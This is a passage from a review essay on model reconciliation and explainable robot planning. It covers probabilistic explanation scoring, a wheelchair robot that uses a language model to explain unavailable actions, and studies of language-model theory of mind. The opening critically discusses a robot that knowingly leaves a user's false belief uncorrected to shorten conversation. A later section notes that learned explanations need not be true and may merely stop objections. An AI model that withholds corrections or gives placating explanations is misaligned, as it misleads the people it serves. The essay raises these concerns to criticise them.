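The opposite problem is more serious. Fetch's one-line explanation left its user with a false belief, and a robot that asks questions can leave one uncorrected more deliberately. Suppose a robot takes a ramp because it has no key card for the lift. It asks whether the user thinks the lift is working. The user says no, but the lift works. Because the ramp is the best route in the user's mental model, the robot has no reason to say anything. The user may then push a heavy trolley up the ramp because of a mistake that the robot detected but didn't correct.

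Sreedharan and colleagues concede that this could count as lying by omission. In their defence, people also select what to explain, and schools teach Newton's physics before Einstein's. But a teacher simplifies to help the student, while the robot does so to end the conversation sooner. A sensible rule might be to correct any false belief that an answer reveals, even if the plan doesn't depend on it, since this would usually add only a sentence.

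### When the user is only fairly sure

So far, we have assumed that every possible user is completely certain of their beliefs. But a real user may think that a corridor is probably crowded, and an explanation may only need to make them more confident. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2025) extends the earlier logic-based hitting-set approach to such beliefs.

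They give each statement a weight, and higher weights mean greater certainty. The probability of a possible world, meaning one way that all the facts could be, is proportional to exp(the total weight of the statements true in it). For example, take two statements, with weights from the paper and invented facts:

- "Corridor A is crowded" has weight 1.
- "If corridor A is crowded, the robot avoids it" has weight 2.

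The second statement counts as true whenever the corridor isn't crowded. This gives four worlds:

| Corridor A crowded? | Robot avoids it? | Total weight | exp(weight) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3 | 20.1 | 0.53 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 2.7 | 0.07 |
| No | Yes | 2 | 7.4 | 0.20 |
| No | No | 2 | 7.4 | 0.20 |

The probability that the robot avoids the corridor is therefore 0.53 + 0.20 = 0.73. An explanation *ε* has to raise the probability of the conclusion φ, and its explanatory gain measures by how much:

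*G*(*ε*, φ) = log₂( *P*(φ | *ε*) / *P*(φ) )

Any explanation that proves the conclusion raises its probability to 1 and has the greatest possible gain, however far-fetched it is. Vasileiou and colleagues therefore define explanatory power, which also rewards plausibility. It equals *G*(*ε*, φ) + γ*P*(*ε*), where γ is a constant between 0 and 1 that has nothing to do with the discount on questions. With γ = 0.5, the possible explanations compare as follows:

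| Explanation | New probability of the conclusion | Gain | Probability of the explanation | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The corridor is crowded | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| The robot avoids it when it's crowded | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Both | 1 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

The first statement has more gain than the second but is less plausible, so they have equal power. Giving both is best.

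These explanations use a single set of beliefs. For model reconciliation, the robot has its own statements, which it treats as certain, and the user has weighted ones. An explanation then has two parts: *ε*⁺, which the robot tells the user, and *ε*⁻, which it asks the user to reject. Its gain is:

log₂( *P*(φ | *ε*⁺) / *P*(φ) ) + log₂( *P*(*ε*⁺ | not *ε*⁻) / *P*(*ε*⁺) )

All the probabilities here are the user's. Suppose the user believes, with weight 2 each, that today is Sunday and that corridor A isn't crowded on Sundays. They give a probability of 0.5 to the robot avoiding it. The robot says, "The corridor is crowded, and I avoid crowded corridors." If the user accepts this, the probability rises to 1, which is a gain of 1. But the user initially gives the robot's statement a probability of only 0.096. Rejecting the belief about Sundays raises that to 0.5, for a further gain of log₂(0.5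 / 0.096) ≈ 2.4. The total is about 3.4. (The paper gives 3.47 because it rounds 0.096 to 0.09.)

The second term grows as the robot's statement becomes less believable, so an explanation can score highly because it contradicts the user. Another explanation that proved the same conclusion without contradicting anything would have a gain of only 1 and a power of at most 1.5. The explanation that requires the user to give up a firm belief would therefore score higher, which seems backwards for a method meant to reduce conflict.

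The paper also applies the measure to an office robot whose user thinks the shorter corridor is clear. The explanation raises the user's probability that the robot would avoid that corridor from 0.4 to 0.7, and the probability of the robot's statements from 0.15 to 1. The paper reports a gain of 3.04, but these figures give about 3.54.

Comparing every explanation would take too long, so the program finds the *k* most probable worlds in which the conclusion is true and looks for an explanation among the statements true in all of them. In the preprint, Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024) tested the version for model reconciliation with *k* = 200 on planning, scheduling and random logic problems. Depending on how much the two models differed, it solved 24 to 28 of the planning problems and failed to finish 9 to 13 within 500 seconds. The researchers assigned the weights at random, so the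 tests measured speed, not whether the explanations would convince anyone.

### When the robot is unsure too

The robot may also be unsure about the world. *Model Reconciliation via Cost-Optimal Explanations in Probabilistic Logic Programming* (Tang, Vasileiou and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) represents what both the robot and the user believe as degrees of belief. Each model is a ProbLog program made up of facts with probabilities and rules without them.

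Suppose a robot mower stays in its shed because it thinks the grass is wet. With numbers from the paper, the two models could be:

| | Robot | User |
|---|---|---|
| It rained | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| The sprinkler was on | 0.7 | (hasn't considered it) |
| Rules | Rain or the sprinkler makes grass wet | Rain makes grass wet |

The method compares the most probable scenario in which the grass is wet with the most probable one in which it is dry. For the robot, these are rain and sprinkler together (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) and neither (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). For the user, they are rain (0.3) and no rain (0.7). The robot therefore considers the wet scenario more probable, while the user favors the dry one. The method looks for the changes with the lowest total weight that would reverse the user's preference. The robot can make one change, raising the user's probability of rain to 0.7, or two, telling the user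 about the sprinkler and its effect on the grass. If every change has a weight of 1, the robot talks about the rain.

Comparing single scenarios can misrepresent what someone believes. A user might think that rain, dew and the sprinkler each had a 0.4 probability of wetting the grass. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%, so they would agree with the mower that the grass is probably wet. But their most probable single scenario is that none of the three happened, which has probability 0.6³ = 0.216. The most probable scenarios in which the grass is wet each have probability 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.144. The program would therefore count this user as believing that the grass is dry, and would correct them.

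Tang and colleagues ran a user study to set the cost of each type of change. They recruited 128 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and kept the responses of 100 who passed checks on attention and coherence. Participants read pairs of explanations from an agent that decides whether a warehouse should deliver goods, and chose the one that better clarified its reasoning. A statistical model converted the choices into costs, with lower costs for the more popular changes:

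| Change to the user's model | Cost |
|---|---|
| Add a fact | 0.87 |
| Change a probability | 0.98 |
| Add a rule | 1.02 |
| Delete a rule | 1.15 |

People most liked learning a new fact and least liked losing a rule, but these preferences were weak. Under the same statistical model, someone choosing between the two would pick the new fact only 1.15 / (0.87 + 1.15) = 57% of the time. Because the costs are so similar, the explanation with the fewest changes nearly always has the lowest cost. A longer explanation can have a lower cost only if the shortest one has at least four changes. The paper describes the costs as relative cognitive effort, but it measured which explanation people preferred, and people can prefer an explanation that takes more effort to read.

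The program saves time by ignoring any change in a belief's probability that doesn't cross 0.5. It can do this because the most probable scenario in which a conclusion holds is at least as probable as the most probable one in which it fails exactly when at least one chain of reasons for the conclusion contains only conditions with a probability of 0.5 or more. In one test with 20 facts and 10 rules, this cut the time from 4.4 seconds to 0.035 seconds.

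The method handles larger models better when the robot has to persuade a user that something is probable than when it has to persuade them that something is improbable. In the first case, the robot has to establish only one chain of reasons, which took less than 0.35 seconds on average even with 1,000 facts and 500 rules. In the second, it has to break every chain. The exact search took up to 8.8 seconds on average with 100 facts, and with 1,000 most runs reached the ten-minute limit. An approximate version found explanations in 0.9 to 18.9 seconds, but their average costs were between 57 and 80. Each change adds at most 1.15 to the cost, so an explanation with a cost of 80 contains at least 70 changes, and few users would read that many.

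### What the user believes and how strongly

These methods deal with different kinds of uncertainty. A probability of 0.7 could mean that seven in ten users are sure the corridor is clear, or that one user is 70% sure. In the first case, the robot should ask the user what they believe. In the second, asking won't remove the uncertainty, so the robot needs to give the user a reason to become more or less confident.

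| Method | Unsure what the user believes | User unsure | Robot unsure about the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformant, conditional and anytime explanations | Yes | No | No |
| Vasileiou and colleagues' reconciliation | Yes, but not separately from the next column | Yes | No |
| Tang and colleagues' reconciliation | No | Yes | Yes |

Vasileiou and colleagues give both kinds of uncertainty as reasons for their approach but represent them with one set of weights, so their program can't tell a divided group from a hesitant individual. Tang and colleagues consider only the individual's uncertainty and assume that the robot knows the user's probabilities. The robot may not need exact values, because under the halfway rule it mostly needs to know whether each probability is above or below 0.5. It could find out by asking, "Do you think it probably rained?" A program could then combine these graded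 beliefs with a tree of questions, though neither paper does this.

All three methods also need someone to supply a list of possible beliefs and their probabilities. Sreedharan and colleagues point to programs that learn such lists from earlier plans or track a user's knowledge over time, but in their tests they treated every uncertain belief as equally likely to be present or absent. Vasileiou and colleagues leave the question to future work. A list can also omit a belief that matters. If the user thinks there is a tunnel between the buildings and the robot's list doesn't include that belief, an explanation with a calculated robustness of 1 will still fail.

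## An assistive robot that guesses the user's beliefs with a language model

In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that doesn't need a list of what its user might believe. When the user asks a question, a program uses a language model to find where the user and the robot seem to disagree. If the robot is wrong, the user can correct it.

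The robot is a wheelchair with an arm, designed to help people with severe motor impairments do everyday tasks. The user steers the gripper towards an object with a joystick, and the robot offers the actions it considers possible there, such as grasping the object. If the user chooses one, the user and the robot complete it together. If the robot doesn't offer an action the user expects, the user is stuck and needs to know why it is missing.

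### From a question to a difference in beliefs

The robot has three models:

- The object database lists the kinds of object it knows, such as green_mug.
- The world model lists the objects it has currently located.
- The action model contains preconditions in PDDL and sorts actions into those available now and those with an unmet precondition, which count as blocked.

In Besch and colleagues' main example, the user asks why the robot can't grasp a "greenish cup". The language model picks out the action, the object and the adjective, and the program then makes up to four checks:

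1. Does the database contain this kind of object? The language model matches "greenish cup" to green_mug. Without a match, the robot would reply that it doesn't know the object.
2. Is the action available? If so, the robot would tell the user to go ahead, but here it isn't.
3. Is the object in the world model? It isn't, so the search ends and the robot explains that it hasn't located the mug.
4. Is the action blocked? The program reaches this check only if the robot has located the object. It then names the missing precondition. If the action is neither available nor blocked, the program assumes that nobody has trained the robot to do it.

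The language model also words the reply. The researchers asked the real robot five questions, which cover every possible result:

| Question | Content of the reply | What the user apparently believed |
|---|---|---|
| Why can't you pick up the pineapple? | It isn't in the object database | The robot knows about pineapples |
| Why can't you cut the apple? | The robot can't cut apples | The robot can cut apples |
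| Why can't you pick up the mug? | The mug isn't in the world model | The robot has located the mug |
| Why can't you pick up the mug now? | It should be possible | (no real difference) |
| Why can't you pick up the thermos? | The gripper has to be free | The robot can pick it up right now |

The program assumes that the user expects the action to work, finds the first obstacle in the robot's own models, and attributes the opposite belief to the user. This is simpler than predicting the difference between two mental models, which is how Besch and colleagues describe it. The language model mostly matches words. This division of labour is sensible because the reason comes from the robot's models, so the language model doesn't have to invent one.

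### When the user knows better

The user can dispute the explanation. If the dispute is about an object missing from the robot's world model, such as a mug, a vision-language model searches for it in the robot's camera image. If the model finds the mug, it suggests how to move the wheelchair for a clearer view, so that the robot's usual perception software can detect the mug. If it doesn't find the mug, or moving doesn't help, the program adds the mug to the world model based on what the user said. It then asks the user to steer the gripper to the mug, which gives the robot the mug's position.

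If the robot says a precondition is missing, the user might object, "But the microwave is open!" The language model matches this to a fact in the world model, and the program overwrites that fact. The engineer who fitted Fetch with a heavier base could have used something similar, although this robot accepts corrections only about the current situation. It can't learn a new kind of object or a new skill from a user, because that usually requires an expert.

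This restriction matters because a language error can put a question in the wrong category. If the language model doesn't recognise the user's word for a cabinet, the robot will reply that it doesn't know the object. The user can then only try another word, even though the robot may have information about the cabinet.

Overwriting a fact also reverses the assumption behind formal model reconciliation, which takes the robot's model as the standard. Here the user's correction overrides the robot's model. That makes sense for a mug in plain view, but users can be wrong, for example about whether a door is fully open. The researchers report no tests with mistaken corrections.

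### Tests of the system, not of its users

On the real robot, the researchers gave the commands and asked the questions themselves. The robot answered all five questions in the table correctly. In a second sequence, it offered to grasp a greenish cup and a thermos only after the researchers corrected it, and it then completed both actions under shared control. This sequence left out the suggestions for moving the wheelchair.

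The researchers also tested the system on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the robot with the same models. They prepared 40 episodes, each with a photograph, a matching world model and a user's question, and ran each one three times. One of the researchers and the language model itself graded the 120 results, and the published accuracy is the average of their grades:

| Task | Episodes | Results | Accuracy |
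|---|---|---|---|
| Explain that the robot hasn't located an object | 13 | 39 | 100% |
| Explain an unmet precondition | 11 | 33 | 78.8% |
| The same, with a dictionary of unusual names | 11 | 33 | 92.4% |
| Suggest how to recover | 16 | 48 | 78.1% |

The model's grades of its own answers agreed closely with the researcher's (Cohen's κ = 0.91), so self-grading is less of a concern than the small number of episodes. With 11 episodes, one that always fails lowers accuracy by 9 percentage points.

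Most failures to explain a precondition came from odd names in the database. The kitchen cabinet was called "ikea bagganas", after the product, and the language model sometimes took it for an IKEA bag. The researchers found this by inspecting the failures, wrote a dictionary of such names, and repeated the test on the same 11 episodes. The number of correct results rose from 26 to an average of 30.5, but the gain may be smaller for objects that weren't involved in the failures they inspected.

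Most of the errors in recovery seem to have been wrong directions for the wheelchair, perhaps because vision-language models are poor at spatial reasoning. The language model also had trouble with adjectives. In a preliminary example, it concluded that a "greenish mug" was in the world model because a green apple was there. Besch and colleagues used a fairly small model, Mistral-Small-3.2, that runs on a workstation beside the robot, so a larger one might avoid some of these mistakes.

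For comparison, the same language model received the photographs and general information about the robot, but not the contents of the robot's models. It did considerably worse on all three tasks, which is unsurprising because it had no information about what the robot had failed to detect. The comparison shows that the explanations need the robot's models, but it doesn't show that four separate checks work better than putting all three models into one prompt.

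None of these experiments tested whether the system guessed a person's beliefs correctly, because the right answer depended on the question and the robot's models rather than a real user's beliefs. None of the robot's intended users took part, and Besch and colleagues leave a user study to future work.

### Learning what puzzles people

An earlier method learns from people's reactions instead. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a warehouse robot that makes a detour to an inspection station while carrying a box. A new employee doesn't know that the box is fragile or that fragile boxes need inspection. The robot has a list of possible messages, each about part of its model, but no description of the employee's beliefs.

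The learning signal is a yes-or-no label. People watch the robot and mark each step as understandable or not, having read some of the messages. A decision tree learns to predict the label from the step and the messages. To explain a journey, the program then chooses the set of messages *E* that minimises:

cost(*E*) + α × (number of steps that would still puzzle the user)

Suppose each message adds 1 to the score, α is 2, and only the detour is puzzling. Giving no message scores 2. The message "Fragile boxes need to be inspected at station #1" scores 1 if it removes the puzzlement, and adding "This box is fragile" raises the total to 2. The program therefore gives only the first message. If α were below 1, it would give none.

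Sreedharan and colleagues recruited 45 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, showed each of them eight journeys, and gave them messages in random order after the first. After training on labels from people, the tree predicted that the inspection rule alone was enough, presumably because people could infer that the box was fragile. A minimally complete explanation would have included both facts, so learning from labels can capture inferences that the formal method leaves out.

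The researchers discarded data from seven participants who had found nothing puzzling in the first journey. On data from the other 38, the tree had an average cross-validation score of 0.935. This is hard to interpret without knowing how many steps puzzled people. If only one step in 15 did, a program that called every step understandable would be right 93% of the time.

All the participants had also received the same background information, because the study was meant to test whether similar people react similarly enough for a program to learn from them. The study doesn't show how well the method works for users who believe different things. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest grouping users by type and learning a separate tree for each group, but the robot would still have to work out each new user's group.

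The label also records only whether a step seems understandable. People can be satisfied with empty explanations, so a tree might learn which messages stop them from objecting instead of which ones inform them. The researchers note that the method does not require the messages to be true.

### Learning beliefs from an argument

*Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2025) presents Persona, a method for estimating an individual user's beliefs during a conversation. It uses the user's confidence in each of the agent's arguments and the counterarguments the user chooses.

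Suppose an assistant and a user are discussing a venue for a company event. Three statements are in question: the venue is suitable, it has a large hall, and it has parking. They can be true or false in eight combinations, and the program starts by giving each combination a probability of 1/8. The assistant argues, "It has a large hall, and that makes it suitable." Two of the eight combinations fit this argument.

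The user rates their confidence at 0.6. People use such scales differently, so the program uses two personal parameters to convert the rating into a probability, which is 0.67 in the paper's worked example. The program divides 0.67 between the two combinations that fit the argument and 0.33 among the other six. The estimated probability that the user thinks the venue is suitable rises from 50% to 78%.

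The user then replies, "There's no parking, and without parking it isn't suitable", with a converted probability of 0.9. The two combinations that fit this reply now have a total probability of 0.9, and the estimate falls to 9%. Each update sets the probability of the latest argument to the user's value, regardless of the program's previous estimate, so one careless rating can change the estimate a lot.

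Tang and colleagues recruited 200 people through Prolific for a conversation of up to five rounds about a fictional venue, and kept the data from 184. Participants chose each counterargument from three options. After each round, they ranked four perspectives on the venue, which gave the researchers something to compare the estimates with. The table gives the share of participants for whom the program's ranking had a correlation of at least 0.75 with their own:

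| Method | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 37.5% | 39.1% | 40.8% | 46.7% |
| Same updates without the adjusted ratings | 32.6% | 35.3% | 38.0% | 45.1% |
| Better of two earlier methods | 26.1% | 26.6% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

A random ranking of four items would reach this level about 17% of the time. Persona did much better than chance, but even in the last round it closely matched fewer than half the participants. Adjusting the ratings to the person helped a little in rounds 2 to 4 and made no significant difference in round 5.

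The participants were discussing a venue with an assistant, not asking about a robot's plan, and the estimates did not determine what the assistant told them. The study is therefore evidence that a program can learn something about people's beliefs from dialogue, but not that doing so leads to better explanations. Tang and colleagues mention planning as a future application.

### Answering a belief the user never held

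If the robot knows the user's beliefs, formal model reconciliation guarantees that its plan is optimal in the corrected mental model. None of these three methods offers that guarantee. The wheelchair robot explains only why a single action is unavailable and doesn't compare plans. A user who is told that the robot hasn't located the mug may ask again once it has, only to learn that the gripper is full.

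A fluent answer can also address the wrong belief. Someone who asks why the robot can't pick up the mug may already know that it hasn't located the mug and want to know why it hasn't. That person would learn nothing new from the reply "the mug is not part of my world representation." A more capable language model could guess at the user's reasons more freely, but it could also make up beliefs. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2025) uses the term "unsupported beliefs" for beliefs that a language model attributes to a speaker because they sound plausible, without basis in the dialogue or the surroundings.

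Other experiments also suggest caution. In *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 how a human observer would see a robot's behaviour, including Fetch's habit of tucking and crouching. The models did very well on plain descriptions but failed when the researchers added details that shouldn't have mattered, such as a label on Fetch that the observer couldn't read. Those models are now old, so the exact failures may not recur.

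A language model that uses information about a person's beliefs well may still not try to obtain it. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, 2026), OpenAI's o3 tried to persuade someone to choose one of three policies by revealing selected facts. It excelled when it was told what the other person knew and valued, but did no better than chance when it had to find out. People did moderately well in both cases. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) attributes similar failures to the models not asking questions such as "What do you know?", as people did. Newer models may ask more readily. *BASIS* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants, found that models could also infer a user's beliefs correctly and still not act on them.

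Besch and colleagues would reply to such worries that the user can correct the robot. This is a good reply when the robot is wrong about something the user can see. If the robot mistakes an apple for a mug and says the grasp is possible, the user can object and start the same recovery procedure. The person who wanted to know why the robot hadn't located the mug would also get some help, since objecting could lead to a suggestion for moving the wheelchair.

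The evidence for this reply is thin, though. It consists of the two recovered grasps on the real robot, with the researchers as users, and 48 simulated recovery suggestions, about a fifth of them wrong. These tests covered errors in the robot's view of the world. The researchers didn't test whether users notice when an explanation is based on a wrong guess about their beliefs, or what they do next. A user who is wrongly told that the robot was never trained to open the cabinet may believe it and stop asking.
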